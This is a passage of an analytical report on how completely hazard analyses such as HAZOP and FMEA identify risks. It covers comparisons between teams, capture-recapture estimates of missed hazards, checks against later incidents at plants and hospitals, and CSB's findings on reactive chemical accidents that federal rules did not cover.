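Some of the spread came from misunderstandings that closer contact with the plant's staff would have prevented. The teams assumed lengths from 5 to 1,500 metres for one pipe. Lauridsen and colleagues write that after the organisers fixed details like this and the teams recalculated, most estimates of accident frequency agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100. But in their summary of the results, the highest estimate is 615 times the lowest for failure of the ship's unloading arm, and 3,133 times the lowest for rupture of a truck's tank.

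The teams disagreed most, by a factor of 14,000, about how often the arm that unloads a truck would break or come loose. One team divided this event into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while connected, a flange is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. The team found general failure data only for the broken arm. It had to guess the other three frequencies, and those guesses dominated its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. They may be right, since general failure data can already include some of these mishaps. But this team estimated frequencies for causes that the others did not treat separately, and it is plausible that a truck would drive off while still connected. Rejecting its estimate as an outlier could therefore discard the most thorough analysis of that event.

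With one exception, the teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood than on the numerical estimates. In their first estimates, the six teams that calculated probabilities all ranked rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely events, and four of them ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. The seventh team counted how many independent faults each accident would need, and it ranked the truck's tank among the most likely events and the ship's arm among the least likely. Counting faults doesn't account for how common each one is, so an accident that needs one extremely rare fault looks more likely than one that needs four everyday faults. If the teams had screened hazards by likelihood alone, the six could have dropped the truck's tank from the list, while the seventh could have kept it and dropped the ship's arm.

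Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that extending the agreement on the main scenarios to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them. The project also excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, so it did not test whether the teams would have noticed a bypassed switch or a missing supervisor.

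In an earlier exercise, from 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared risk studies of a single plant by eleven expert teams working independently. A contract listed in CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, suggests that this plant was also an ammonia store. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report "very large differences" in the final results but give no figures. They add that the exercise could not trace the causes of these differences in enough detail, which the later project set out to do.

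National practice probably explains part of the spread in both exercises. *An international comparison of four quantitative risk assessment approaches* describes a test in which organisations from France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Belgium's Walloon Region assessed the same fictitious gas plant. Their approaches were "very different", even though all four were meant to support decisions about land use and licensing.

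### Two methods in one clinic

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, directly measured the overlap between the lists that two methods produced. They studied a London service in which pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting. Five staff members used SWIFT, and five others from the same professions used HFMEA, a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare. Both groups worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks.

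| | SWIFT list | HFMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |
| Total risks | 61 | 72 |

The numbers of matches differ slightly because one broad entry can cover two narrower ones. More than half of each list had no counterpart on the other. The HFMEA group gave 12 hazards its highest risk rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all. Those seven included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. The SWIFT group singled out three hazards as especially important. The HFMEA group had listed two of them but had not rated them as high risk, so a clinic that acted only on HFMEA's top-rated entries would not have addressed them.

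Matching the entries also took judgement. Two researchers first compared the lists separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then added the "partly matched" category for cases such as "unaware of patient transport needs", which covers only one of the special requirements that the HFMEA group had in mind.

The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the methods, because the groups contained different people and the SWIFT session lasted two hours while the HFMEA session lasted six. Potts and colleagues also describe a 2009 test in which Nada Shebl and two colleagues had two groups apply FMEA to the same process. The groups mapped the process similarly, but few risks appeared on both lists. Different people can evidently produce very different lists even with the same method.

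Both groups in the London service left out risks at least as important as the ones they disagreed about. Earlier investigations had found serious problems in communication with family doctors and other health services, but these were largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the service takes blood samples. The HFMEA group discussed patients' understanding of their treatment more generally, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the structure of the session. Both groups had worked from a diagram that covered only tasks under the service's own control, so problems between organisations were mostly out of scope from the start.

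### When one method produces a longer list

MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, compared HAZOPs of three oil and gas facilities with Process Flow Failure Modes (PFFM). In PFFM, someone follows the flow through the plant before the team meets and writes down ways in which each component could fail or an operator could make a mistake. MacGregor names no seller of PFFM, but heads Sapphire Engineering Services, facilitates hazard reviews and has promoted the method in print since 2004, so is not a neutral judge of it.

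The PFFM list was longer than the HAZOP list at all three facilities, with 93 causes against 62 at a heavy oil facility, 119 against 72 at a gas well, and 1,470 against 688 at a coking unit, which cracks heavy oil with heat. MacGregor concludes that the comparison "proves" PFFM superior.

Part of the advantage is probably real. The heavy oil HAZOP did not consider a loss of electrical power or of the compressed air that operates the valves. MacGregor says the HAZOP teams assumed they had covered such failures by considering pumps and valves individually. But one power cut can stop several pumps at once, and considering each pump individually can miss this. Baybutt describes the same weakness with combined failures.

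However, counting causes favours a method that produces entries from a template. PFFM has six standard questions for every stream entering the area under study and eight causes for every truck unloading into a tank. At the coking unit, the PFFM team listed more than twice as many causes as the HAZOP but made only about a third more recommendations. The comparison of recommendations may slightly understate PFFM's performance, because the company had already carried out some of the HAZOP's recommendations.

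The comparison was also uneven, because the PFFM lists for the two smaller facilities were prepared at a desk rather than by a full team. They left out things the HAZOP teams knew from experience, such as special maintenance concerns and the risk of forest fires. A full team did use PFFM at the coking unit, but the HAZOP still contained 95 causes that the PFFM team had not listed. Even on MacGregor's figures, a company that replaced one method with the other would lose some entries.

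MacGregor also suggests that one facilitator's HAZOPs could leave 32.5 potential serious incidents unidentified in a year. The calculation multiplies 3,253 missed causes by two estimates, that 10% of them could release material and that 10% of those lack adequate safeguards. If both shares were 1%, the answer would be about 0.3, so the figure of 32.5 is far less precise than it looks.

HAZOP also did worse in a comparison of methods for analysing oxygen therapy on hospital wards. *The evaluation of methods for the prospective patient safety hazard analysis* found that FMEA and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) covered the system better. But the researchers had to adjust HAZOP more than the other methods before they could use it, so the result may not apply to chemical plants, which engineers developed HAZOP for.

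Seligmann and colleagues tried STPA and FMEA on the same system. These methods are even harder to compare by counting entries, because their entries are of different kinds. For example, one stuck sensor could lead to three unsafe commands, and a single unsafe command could have six causes. The longer list might therefore cover fewer accidents. A fairer test would give both teams the same number of hours and count how many accidents from a separate set an engineer could have prevented using each list.

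### Estimating the hazards that nobody listed

Two overlapping lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are missing from both. Biologists use this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag some animals, release them and later see what share of a new catch has tags.

Suppose team A lists 60 hazards, team B lists 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's hazards. If it has also found half of all the hazards, its 50 entries are half of the total:

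estimated total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100.

Together, the teams have listed 80 different hazards (60 + 50 − 30). About 20 are therefore missing from both lists.

This calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the first team found it. That is unlikely if the analysts have similar training, because they tend to notice the same easy hazards and overlook the same difficult ones. Suppose a plant has 40 easy hazards, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 160 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would list about 52 hazards, and about 34 would appear on both lists, so the formula would estimate a total of about 80. Together the teams would have listed about 70, so they would appear to have missed only about 10 hazards when they had actually missed about 130.

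The estimate can also be too high. If the teams use methods designed to find different kinds of hazard, or if a reviewer doesn't recognise that two descriptions refer to the same hazard, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total rises.

Potts and colleagues used a slightly adjusted version of the formula to estimate that the warfarin service had 190 risks. The two groups had listed about 110 between them. The researchers counted each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full ones would reduce the estimate to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260. All three estimates probably undercount problems between organisations, because the shared diagram led both groups away from them.

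Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the formula to two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. The contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent 344 and 350 hours on three related safety tasks. Independent auditors compared the contractors' lists halfway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

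| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Different hazards listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, each contractor had listed between 85% and 88% of the estimated total. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the process had matured, which is plausible. But the final estimate of about 47 hazards is lower than the 56 that the contractors had already listed halfway through. The contractors may have removed or merged entries as their designs changed. The second auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, may also have matched entries more generously. We cannot tell from the formula which explanation is right, so the apparent improvement is weak evidence that fewer hazards were missing.

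The contractors also disagreed about severity, giving the same rating at the end to only 23 of the 35 hazards that both had listed. One contractor rated two of the hazards "negligible" and the other rated them "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. With only one contractor, though, there would have been no second rating to compare, and a hazard wrongly rated "negligible" is easy to screen out.

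### What a disagreement proves

These experiments measure how much a hazard list depends on the people and method behind it, but they cannot give the share of actual accidents that the list would cover. If only one of two teams lists a real hazard, the other's list is incomplete, but the missing hazard might never cause an accident. One defence contractor listed excessive vibration and the other did not, yet the equipment might have worked for decades without vibration hurting anyone. A safeguard can also protect against a hazard that nobody wrote down, as when a relief valve fitted in case a reactor overheats also protects it from a pump fault.

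Agreement between teams can also mislead, since seven similar teams could all leave out the same hazard. A second team with different training would probably produce a list that overlaps less with the first team's. The lower agreement would look worse, but the company would have more new hazards to check.

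## Written hazard analyses checked against fuller lists and later accidents

Differences between two teams' lists show that gaps exist, but measuring coverage requires comparing an analysis with a fuller list of hazards or with a record of what went wrong. Studies that have done this report coverage from about a third to about nine tenths, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers chose to count.

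### Construction method statements

A method statement describes how a construction crew will carry out a task and what could hurt them. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, compared method statements from three UK projects with the hazards that the writers should have identified, given what was already known. The writers identified at most 89.9% of those hazards on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work with general construction.

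At most 6.7% of the method statements contained every hazard they should have, so a manager who approves one is nearly always approving an incomplete list. This is consistent with the 89.9% figure because long lists are hard to complete. If a job has 25 hazards and each has a 90% chance of being included, only about 7% of statements will contain all 25.

Carter and Smith checked the method statements against existing knowledge, so a hazard that nobody knew about would not lower the score. The percentages are also a poor guide to accidents, because a statement that omits a tenth of the hazards could miss half the accidents if crews meet the omitted hazards every day. The nuclear project scored best, but one project per industry is too few to tell whether the industry's habits were the reason. Carter and Smith also presented their own software for writing better method statements, which gave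 them some interest in finding a problem.

### A distillation unit before and during start-up

*Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) follows one small plant from design to its first runs. The plant belonged to the Danish chemical company Grindsted Products and separated methanol from a urethane product in batches under computer control.

The team first did a HAZOP from the drawings. They followed it with an action error analysis, which takes each step of the operating procedure and asks what happens if the operator does it too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. Then they went through a checklist drawn from about 2,000 accident reports, and finally the plant had its safety officer checks. The share of hazards found rose with each stage:

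| Stage | Cumulative share of hazards identifiable from diagrams |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 99% |
| Accident checklist | 99.5% |
| Safety officer checks | 100% |

The last figure is 100% by definition, because the total was the number of significant hazards the team had found by then, about 200. Start-up revealed about 20 more that no diagram could have shown, such as a drain positioned so that hot water would splash the operator. With these included, the desk analyses had found about 90% of the total, and the HAZOP alone about 32%.

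The 35% figure for HAZOP is surprisingly low, but it is roughly consistent with the changes made to the plant, where the HAZOP of the main vessels led to 12 modifications and the action error analysis to 23. Still, 35% is not a fair measure of HAZOP in general, because the team held its HAZOP before the operating procedures existed and so had little chance of noticing that a valve might stay open from the previous step. A batch plant also has no single normal state to deviate from. The HAZOP took 25 hours of staff time, compared with 45 for the action error analysis.

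The prompts also seem to matter. In an earlier HAZOP of a similar design, the team had no printed list of possible causes and recorded 9 disturbances in the vessels common to both designs. With the list, it recorded 19. The team had more practice by then, so the list may not explain the whole increase.

None of the problems at start-up was an accident, but they show how all four outcomes can arise at one plant. The hazard analysis excluded repair and maintenance from the beginning. The team missed the residue's tendency to form scum, which kept workers from filling a drum in one go. Taylor and colleagues doubt that anyone could have predicted the scum.

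The team foresaw that product might freeze and block the condenser, but they screened out this hazard as not serious because they expected the cooling water to be warm enough. The water was sometimes colder than that, and blockages were more frequent than expected.

The most alarming problem was that a single fault in the controller's output could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle at any time and release boiling methanol. The team had already recorded the general problem on an action sheet, but the wording was ambiguous, and a few partial fixes had made the problem look smaller. The team found it again in the last days of testing. If the valve had opened in production, the accident would have come from a hazard that the team had recorded but not controlled.

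### Hospital analyses and reported incidents

Hospitals are convenient places to check a hazard analysis because their staff report many small incidents. In 2009, two groups applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, at two English teaching hospitals. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the groups' lists with three years of incident reports. They found 52 reports about the drugs and kept 22, excluding cases such as those involving children or patients on dialysis.

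The groups had listed the type of failure in 13 of the 22 incidents (59%). Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. Staff reported omitted doses more often than any other failure, and all the reports dated from January 2009 or earlier, so the groups could have looked them up.

The hazard list at a British radiotherapy centre had a similar gap. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes an FMEA of lung cancer treatment in which seven staff members listed 36 failure modes in about 30 hours of combined work. Over two years, staff reported 38 incidents, and the list covered 25 of them (66%). Nine of the other 13 were delays or appointment problems. In two more, staff failed to take a needed image. In another, a patient did not hear that the aim of the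 treatment had changed, and the last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

Gilmore and Rowbottom explain that the team had talked mainly about things done wrongly, and much less about things not done or done late. The antibiotic groups seem to have done the same. Teams could fix this with little effort by using HAZOP's guide word "no" or STPA's "not given", since with either one people have to ask what happens if a step never takes place.

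Whether a late appointment should count as a hazard is debatable. If only physical harm counts, the nine delays and appointment problems are out of scope and coverage rises to 25 out of 29, or 86%. The clinic in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* checked a report against its risk assessment only if the error could lead to unintended radiation exposure. A late appointment would therefore count as a miss at one centre but not at the other. Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite a similar study by Yang and colleagues in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents, giving 61% coverage.

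Incident reports are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a reporting system contained only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. Staff probably report some kinds of error more readily than others, which could bias the coverage estimate. True coverage for the antibiotics would be 74% if staff reported the unlisted kinds twice as readily as the listed ones, and 42% if they reported them half as readily. The sample is also only 22 incidents, so chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 39% to 77%.

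Listing a hazard does not guarantee a safeguard against it, because FMEA teams usually rank their entries by a "risk priority number". They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. At the radiotherapy centre, calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st out of 36. Positioning the patient up to 5 mm off target scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked near the top.

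A department that dealt only with its ten highest scores would not have reconsidered wrong-patient errors. Their score was low partly because identity checks were already in place, so the ranking can be circular in the same way as screening. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend ranking by severity first, which put this error among the top ten. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores, because a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad.

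### Causes of incidents at process plants

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of disturbances and accidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a databank. They had no finished analyses to check, so they judged whether a plant-wide study would have identified each contributing cause. The four methods were HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis and the management oversight and risk tree, which also covers management failures.

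The judges estimated that the methods would have identified 55% of the causes overall. They put the figure at 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for causes involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. This pattern makes sense because most of the methods start from equipment. But the judges already knew what had happened, which makes it easier to believe that a team would have thought of a cause, so the real figures could well be lower.

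The share of causes that an analysis lists also differs from the share of accidents it covers. Suppose an accident has three causes, each with an independent 55% chance of being in the analysis. There is about a 17% chance that all three are included and about a 91% chance that at least one is. A team could take either number from the same study as "coverage", depending on whether it needs every cause or just one. One may be enough to prevent the accident if the safeguard against that cause works.

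### Comparing total losses

Taylor and colleagues point out that completeness can mean the share of hazards found or the share of the expected loss that those hazards account for. An analysis that misses a hundred trivial hazards but catches the one that could destroy the plant does badly by the first measure and well by the second. In *Calibrating HAZOP Studies*, Stevens and Humphreys, who both worked for the consultancy Arthur D. Little, tried the second measure for fuel and chemical storage depots.

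Researchers compiled a general list of accidents, such as an overfilled tank or a fire on a floating roof, from several HAZOPs. They gave each accident a range of frequencies and a range of losses, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to simulate annual losses worldwide. The simulated losses averaged $53.9 million a year, compared with $48.1 million in their historical record of 52 large losses over 33 years.

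Stevens and Humphreys present this agreement, to within about 12%, as evidence that the HAZOPs were complete. The evidence is weak because errors can cancel out. If the list leaves out an accident that costs $10 million a year and overstates another by the same amount, the total does not change. The inputs were also uncertain enough to produce many different totals. Estimates of how often a tank overfills ranged from about 2.7 in a million to one in a thousand per year, a factor of about 370.

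They also write that accident records contain an example of every accident on their list. This shows that the entries are real, but to show that the list is complete, they would need to check whether each of the 52 losses matches an entry. They had the records to do this but reported the averages instead. The averages may be enough for an insurer setting a premium, but an engineer deciding where to put a valve needs to know which accident is missing.

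### The case for a well-run HAZOP

People who lead HAZOPs for a living tend to be more confident in them. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says it has led many thousands. It says that when the team, drawings and procedures are good, the accidents that happen can be found in the HAZOP report. When a HAZOP has missed one, the firm says, it is usually because the client did not agree to study start-up, shutdown and maintenance while the plant is running. At several sites, the firm has also had two equally expert teams study the same unit. About 80% of their findings overlapped, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found.

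The firm has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it leads and audits HAZOPs and recommends more HAZOP as the remedy. It doesn't list the accidents it checked or give counts from the two-team trials. But its diagnosis fits other evidence. The Danish HAZOP mainly missed hazards that the operating procedures would have shown, and Suokas and Pyy had trouble with maintenance errors. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* describes a study of 68 CSB investigations in which abnormal and non-routine work was among the most common problems.

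The consultancy's own figures are also less reassuring than its conclusion. It says that 70 to 80% of major accidents happen during non-routine operation, and that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited do not cover such operation properly. Suppose the share of accidents is 75%, and a HAZOP of normal operation finds 95% of the scenarios that arise in normal operation and no others. It would cover 0.25 × 0.95, or about 24%, of major accidents. This estimate is pessimistic, because a team studying normal operation will find some scenarios that also arise at start-up. Still, the claim that accidents are usually in the report applies to HAZOPs that cover non-routine operation properly, and by the consultancy's own account most companies do not do these.

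*Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses* (Kaszniak, 2010) also puts much of the blame on how companies use the methods. Kaszniak was at CSB when he first presented the work, and he used its investigations to show how hazards had stayed "undetected or unappreciated". "Undetected" corresponds to accidents that the analyses missed, and "unappreciated" mostly to accidents that they screened out. Because his examples come from accident investigations, they are good evidence of how an analysis can fail but not of how often.

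Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, describes ExxonMobil's refinery and chemical complex at Fawley in England, where he worked. Each repeat HAZOP of a unit found fewer serious risks than the last. In 2017 and 2018, only two root causes of potentially serious incidents there were traced to the risk assessment system. Kenny concludes that the company should spend more of its time checking whether critical safeguards still work.

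This is the company's own classification. An incident that investigators file under "safeguard failed" does not count against the analysis, even if a better analysis would have chosen a different safeguard. Repeat studies could also be finding less because the method keeps missing the same hazards. But Kenny's position is plausible for a site that has already studied its units several times, and an explosion at another ExxonMobil refinery supports part of it.

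### Torrance: a scenario that two analyses had considered

On 18 February 2015, an electrostatic precipitator, a device that removes dust from exhaust gas, exploded at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. ISHN's *CSB* (2016) reports the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's interim finding that a large piece of debris narrowly missed a tank containing tens of thousands of pounds of modified hydrofluoric acid, which could have formed a toxic cloud. About 333,000 people lived within three miles of the refinery.

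Six days earlier, a faulty machine had led the refinery to idle the unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Operators fed steam into the unit's reactor to keep hydrocarbons in the distillation column from flowing back into it. Some escaped through an open flange and kept a maintenance crew from working, so a supervisor reduced the steam flow. Nobody there knew that hydrocarbons were leaking into the column from connected equipment. With less steam to hold them back, the hydrocarbons flowed through the reactor and a leaking valve into the precipitator, where they ignited.

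Two process hazard analyses had considered a combustible mixture igniting in the precipitator, but according to the lead investigator, "no effective safeguards were implemented" against it. On this evidence, the failure was in controlling a hazard that had already been identified, and a third team identifying the same scenario would have added nothing.

Torrance might count as missed under a stricter matching rule that requires the right safeguard in the right place. The investigators also called ExxonMobil's hazard analyses inadequate, because better ones could have identified more effective safeguards, such as emptying the distillation column or blocking it off. The crew was working under a 2012 written exception to normal procedures, and the company had not reviewed whether that exception still suited the unit. If the two analyses recorded the ignition but not the backflow through an idled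 unit, a reader could learn from them where the explosion would happen but not where to stop the hydrocarbons. The findings were provisional, since ExxonMobil had not fully answered 49% of the Board's subpoena requests.

The Torrance explosion therefore supports both the consultants and their critics. The written analysis included the scenario, as the consultants would expect, and the accident happened during non-routine work, where they say HAZOPs are weakest. But including the scenario did not prevent the explosion. Pasman and Rogers write that operators usually have no insight into the HAZOP results for their own plant and sometimes have no access to them, which may be part of the reason.

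### What the four outcomes look like across the studies

The studies that produce percentages mostly measure missed hazards. They record only whether an incident matches an entry on a hazard list. Shebl and colleagues matched 13 incidents to the groups' lists, but the matches did not show whether anybody had acted on those entries. At the radiotherapy centre, most of the listed incidents were arguably successes, because the expected check missed the error in only two of all 38 reports.

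Investigations start with an accident and search for earlier warnings, so they are better at finding hazards that were listed but not controlled. CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management* includes a case at Motiva, a refining company, which investigated a report of an unsafe condition but did not correct the deficiencies. A study that compared only written lists with incidents would count that hazard as fully covered.

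Screened-out hazards are the hardest to count because teams often keep no record of them. The frozen condenser is known only because the Danish researchers kept unusually good notes. Teams may have discussed and then dropped some of the incidents that the hospital studies count as missed. Out-of-scope accidents are also hard to count because researchers often remove them before calculating a percentage, as Shebl and colleagues did with dialysis patients.

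### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Analysis | Yardstick | What was counted | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method statements on three projects | Hazards already known | Hazards | 66.5–89.9% at best |
| HAZOP of the distillation unit | Later analyses of the same diagrams | Hazards | 35% |
| All desk analyses of that unit | The same, plus problems found at start-up | Hazards | About 90% |
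| FMEA of two antibiotics | Staff reports | Incidents | 59% |
| FMEA of lung radiotherapy | Staff reports | Incidents | 66% |
| Four methods, applied in hindsight | Descriptions of plant incidents | Contributing causes | 55% |

The 62.5% average of the four figures in the middle rows (35%, 90%, 59% and 66%) is not meaningful, because two of them come from the same plant and the other two count incidents instead of hazards. The benchmarks also have different weaknesses. A list of known hazards leaves out the unknown ones, and staff reports leave out whatever staff do not notice or do not want to write down. Park and colleagues' figure of one half is a fair summary of the middle of the range, but not an estimate for any particular plant.

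Yardsticks made of accidents also leave out the ones that a good analysis prevented, and the size of that bias depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a plant has a set of possible accidents, each of which would happen once if nothing stopped it. The analysts list a share p of them, and safeguards stop a share s of those listed. Then

coverage = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

Ranking plants by coverage, the share of their accidents that were on their hazard lists, can favor the less safe plant. Take two hypothetical plants with 100 possible accidents each. The first lists 90 and prevents 95% of those, which leaves an average of 4.5 listed accidents and 10 unlisted ones, for a coverage of 31%. The second lists only 60 and prevents half of those, which leaves 30 listed accidents and 40 unlisted ones, for a coverage of 43%. The second plant ranks higher although it has nearly five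 times as many accidents.

Such a count would leave out a real example from Fawley, where several towers could overfill and release liquid through relief valves that open to the air. A similar tower had overfilled at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, and the explosions killed 15 people. ExxonMobil knew about the hazard at Fawley, but an earlier assessment had rated the risk as low, so the company added no equipment.

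A 2018 review found that the worst-affected high-level alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment. Tests of the alarm had fallen from several a year to one every three or four years. Unplanned shutdowns had also made restarts more common, which raised the estimated frequency of the accident tenfold. The reviewers raised the risk rating from low to medium for eight similar towers. If a tower had overfilled before the review, investigators could have classed the accident as one that the assessment had screened out. No tower overfilled, so the case does not appear in accident statistics.

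One way around the problem is to study events in which some safeguards failed and others held. The NRC has done this since 1979 in its accident sequence precursor programme. Its analysts enter an event or fault at a nuclear plant into a risk model of that plant and calculate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

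Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each of which fails once in 50 attempts. If losing both leads to core damage one time in ten, the probability of core damage is one in 25,000. If one generator is already out for repair, the probability rises to one in 500, and the event is a significant precursor even if the other generator works.

This gives the NRC far more events to learn from than core-damage accidents would, and it captures some of the accidents that safeguards prevented. It still does not measure coverage directly, because the calculation depends on a written model. If an event involves a mechanism the model omits, the analysts have to notice the omission and add the mechanism before the result means much. A count of these additions would be closer to a measure of coverage than the probabilities are.

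## Accidents involving substances and contaminants that the rules did not cover

A safety rule may apply only to plants that hold chemicals on a list, in which case it does not cover accidents involving other chemicals. This gap has been measured at least once in the United States, when the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) compared a large set of chemical accidents with the federal lists.

### CSB's count of reactive accidents

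CSB's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers accidents caused by uncontrolled chemical reactions. Staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and insurers' newsletters. They kept US incidents from January 1980 to June 2001 that had serious consequences, such as an injury, significant property damage or an evacuation. They excluded transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacture and ordinary fires in air. Of the 167 remaining incidents, 48 killed a total of 108 people, with 67 of the deaths occurring in 12 incidents.

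CSB then checked the chemicals against two federal rules. OSHA's process safety management rule of 1992 protects workers, and the risk management rule that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1996 protects the public and the environment. Both require companies to analyse hazards, but only for processes that contain at least a set amount of a covered chemical.

| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Could not be determined |
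|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA | 30% of incidents | 50% | 20% |
| EPA | 20% of incidents | 60% | 20% |

CSB says in its summary that "over 50 percent" of the incidents involved chemicals outside the rules, which is a fair rounding of these figures. If every undetermined incident involved a covered chemical, the share covered by OSHA's rule would rise to 50% and the share covered by EPA's to 40%. But some incidents counted as covered may have been outside the rules, because CSB often did not know how much of a chemical was on site.

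CSB also applied the rules to accidents that happened before the rules existed. These early accidents are in one way a better test of a list than later ones. OSHA's rule could not have prevented any accidents before 1992, so its successes do not bias that part of the count. CSB later published the date and known chemicals for each incident, as it announced in *On First Anniversary of Investigation, Board Releases Data*, so readers can try to compare the two periods.

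The 167 incidents are only a sample, and CSB draws no conclusions from them about how often such accidents happen. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of them, none labelled as reactive. Companies had reported to EPA only a quarter of those that occurred between June 1994 and June 1999. An agency would have had trouble finding the problem in its own records, partly because the records had no category for reactive incidents.

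### The instability rating behind OSHA's list

OSHA took the reactive chemicals on its list from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body that rates chemical instability from 0 to 4. A chemical rated 4 can detonate at normal temperature and pressure, while one rated 0 is normally stable even in a fire. OSHA chose the chemicals rated 3 or 4 in the 1975 edition of NFPA's data, which gave it 38 reactive chemicals on a list of 137 entries.

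The ratings of the chemicals in the 167 incidents were as follows:

| NFPA rating | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Not rated | 36% |
| 0 | 21% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 3% |

Chemicals with no rating or the lowest rating account for 57% of the incidents, and chemicals with the two ratings that OSHA used account for 11%. Six labour unions had asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2, which would have raised the share of incidents covered to only 42%.

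NFPA designed the ratings for emergency crews, who need to know what a substance might do in a fire. Its staff told CSB that the ratings were an insufficient basis for a regulatory list because they cover only one aspect of reactivity.

Most of these accidents fell outside the regulations, but CSB found that over 90% involved hazards already documented in literature available to the industry. Companies could have looked up most of the hazards, though federal rules often did not require them to. Information about causes was available for only 37 incidents. One of these involved a previously unknown reactive hazard, and more than 60% involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards.

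### Why a list of single substances cannot describe a reaction

A chemical's toxicity is largely a property of the chemical itself, but its reactivity also depends on its temperature and concentration, what it touches, and whether heat and gas can escape.

In April 1995, workers at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, were blending aluminium powder with sodium hydrosulfite. NFPA rated these 1 and 2, which was too low for OSHA's list. Water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical failure, and the mixture heated up and gave off gas. It ignited while workers were trying to empty the blender, and five of them died. The company that had ordered the blend rated the finished product 3 on its own safety data sheet. That was high enough for OSHA's list, but the list had no entry for the product.

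In 1999 a truck driver brought sodium hydrosulfide solution to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan. The shift supervisor assumed it was the "pickle acid" that usually came at night and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank, which contained ferrous sulfate. The two chemicals reacted to form hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that killed the driver. Neither chemical had an NFPA rating or an OSHA listing.

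Temperature and confinement also affect whether a substance is hazardous. Three firefighters died in Arkansas in 1997 after workers stored sacks of pesticide too close to a hot pipe and the pesticide decomposed. At BP Amoco's plastics plant in Georgia in 2001, a layer of waste polymer hardened inside a tank and blocked its vents. The molten polymer in the middle kept decomposing, and pressure built up from the trapped gas. The tank failed as workers were opening it, killing three people.

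There are far too many possible combinations of chemicals for a regulator to list the dangerous ones. The NFPA standard that OSHA used covered 325 chemicals, which make 52,650 possible pairs. The Chemical Abstracts Service, which keeps records on chemicals, had data on more than 200,000 regulated substances, which make about 20 billion pairs. Each pair could also behave differently at different temperatures. A plant with 40 chemicals has only 780 pairs, which its chemists could put in a table and check. Seven of the nine companies that answered CSB's questions on this used such tables, known as interaction matrices. A plant is therefore much better placed than a federal agency to write this list, although a table of pairs would still miss a reaction that needs three ingredients.

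### Why the agencies kept their lists

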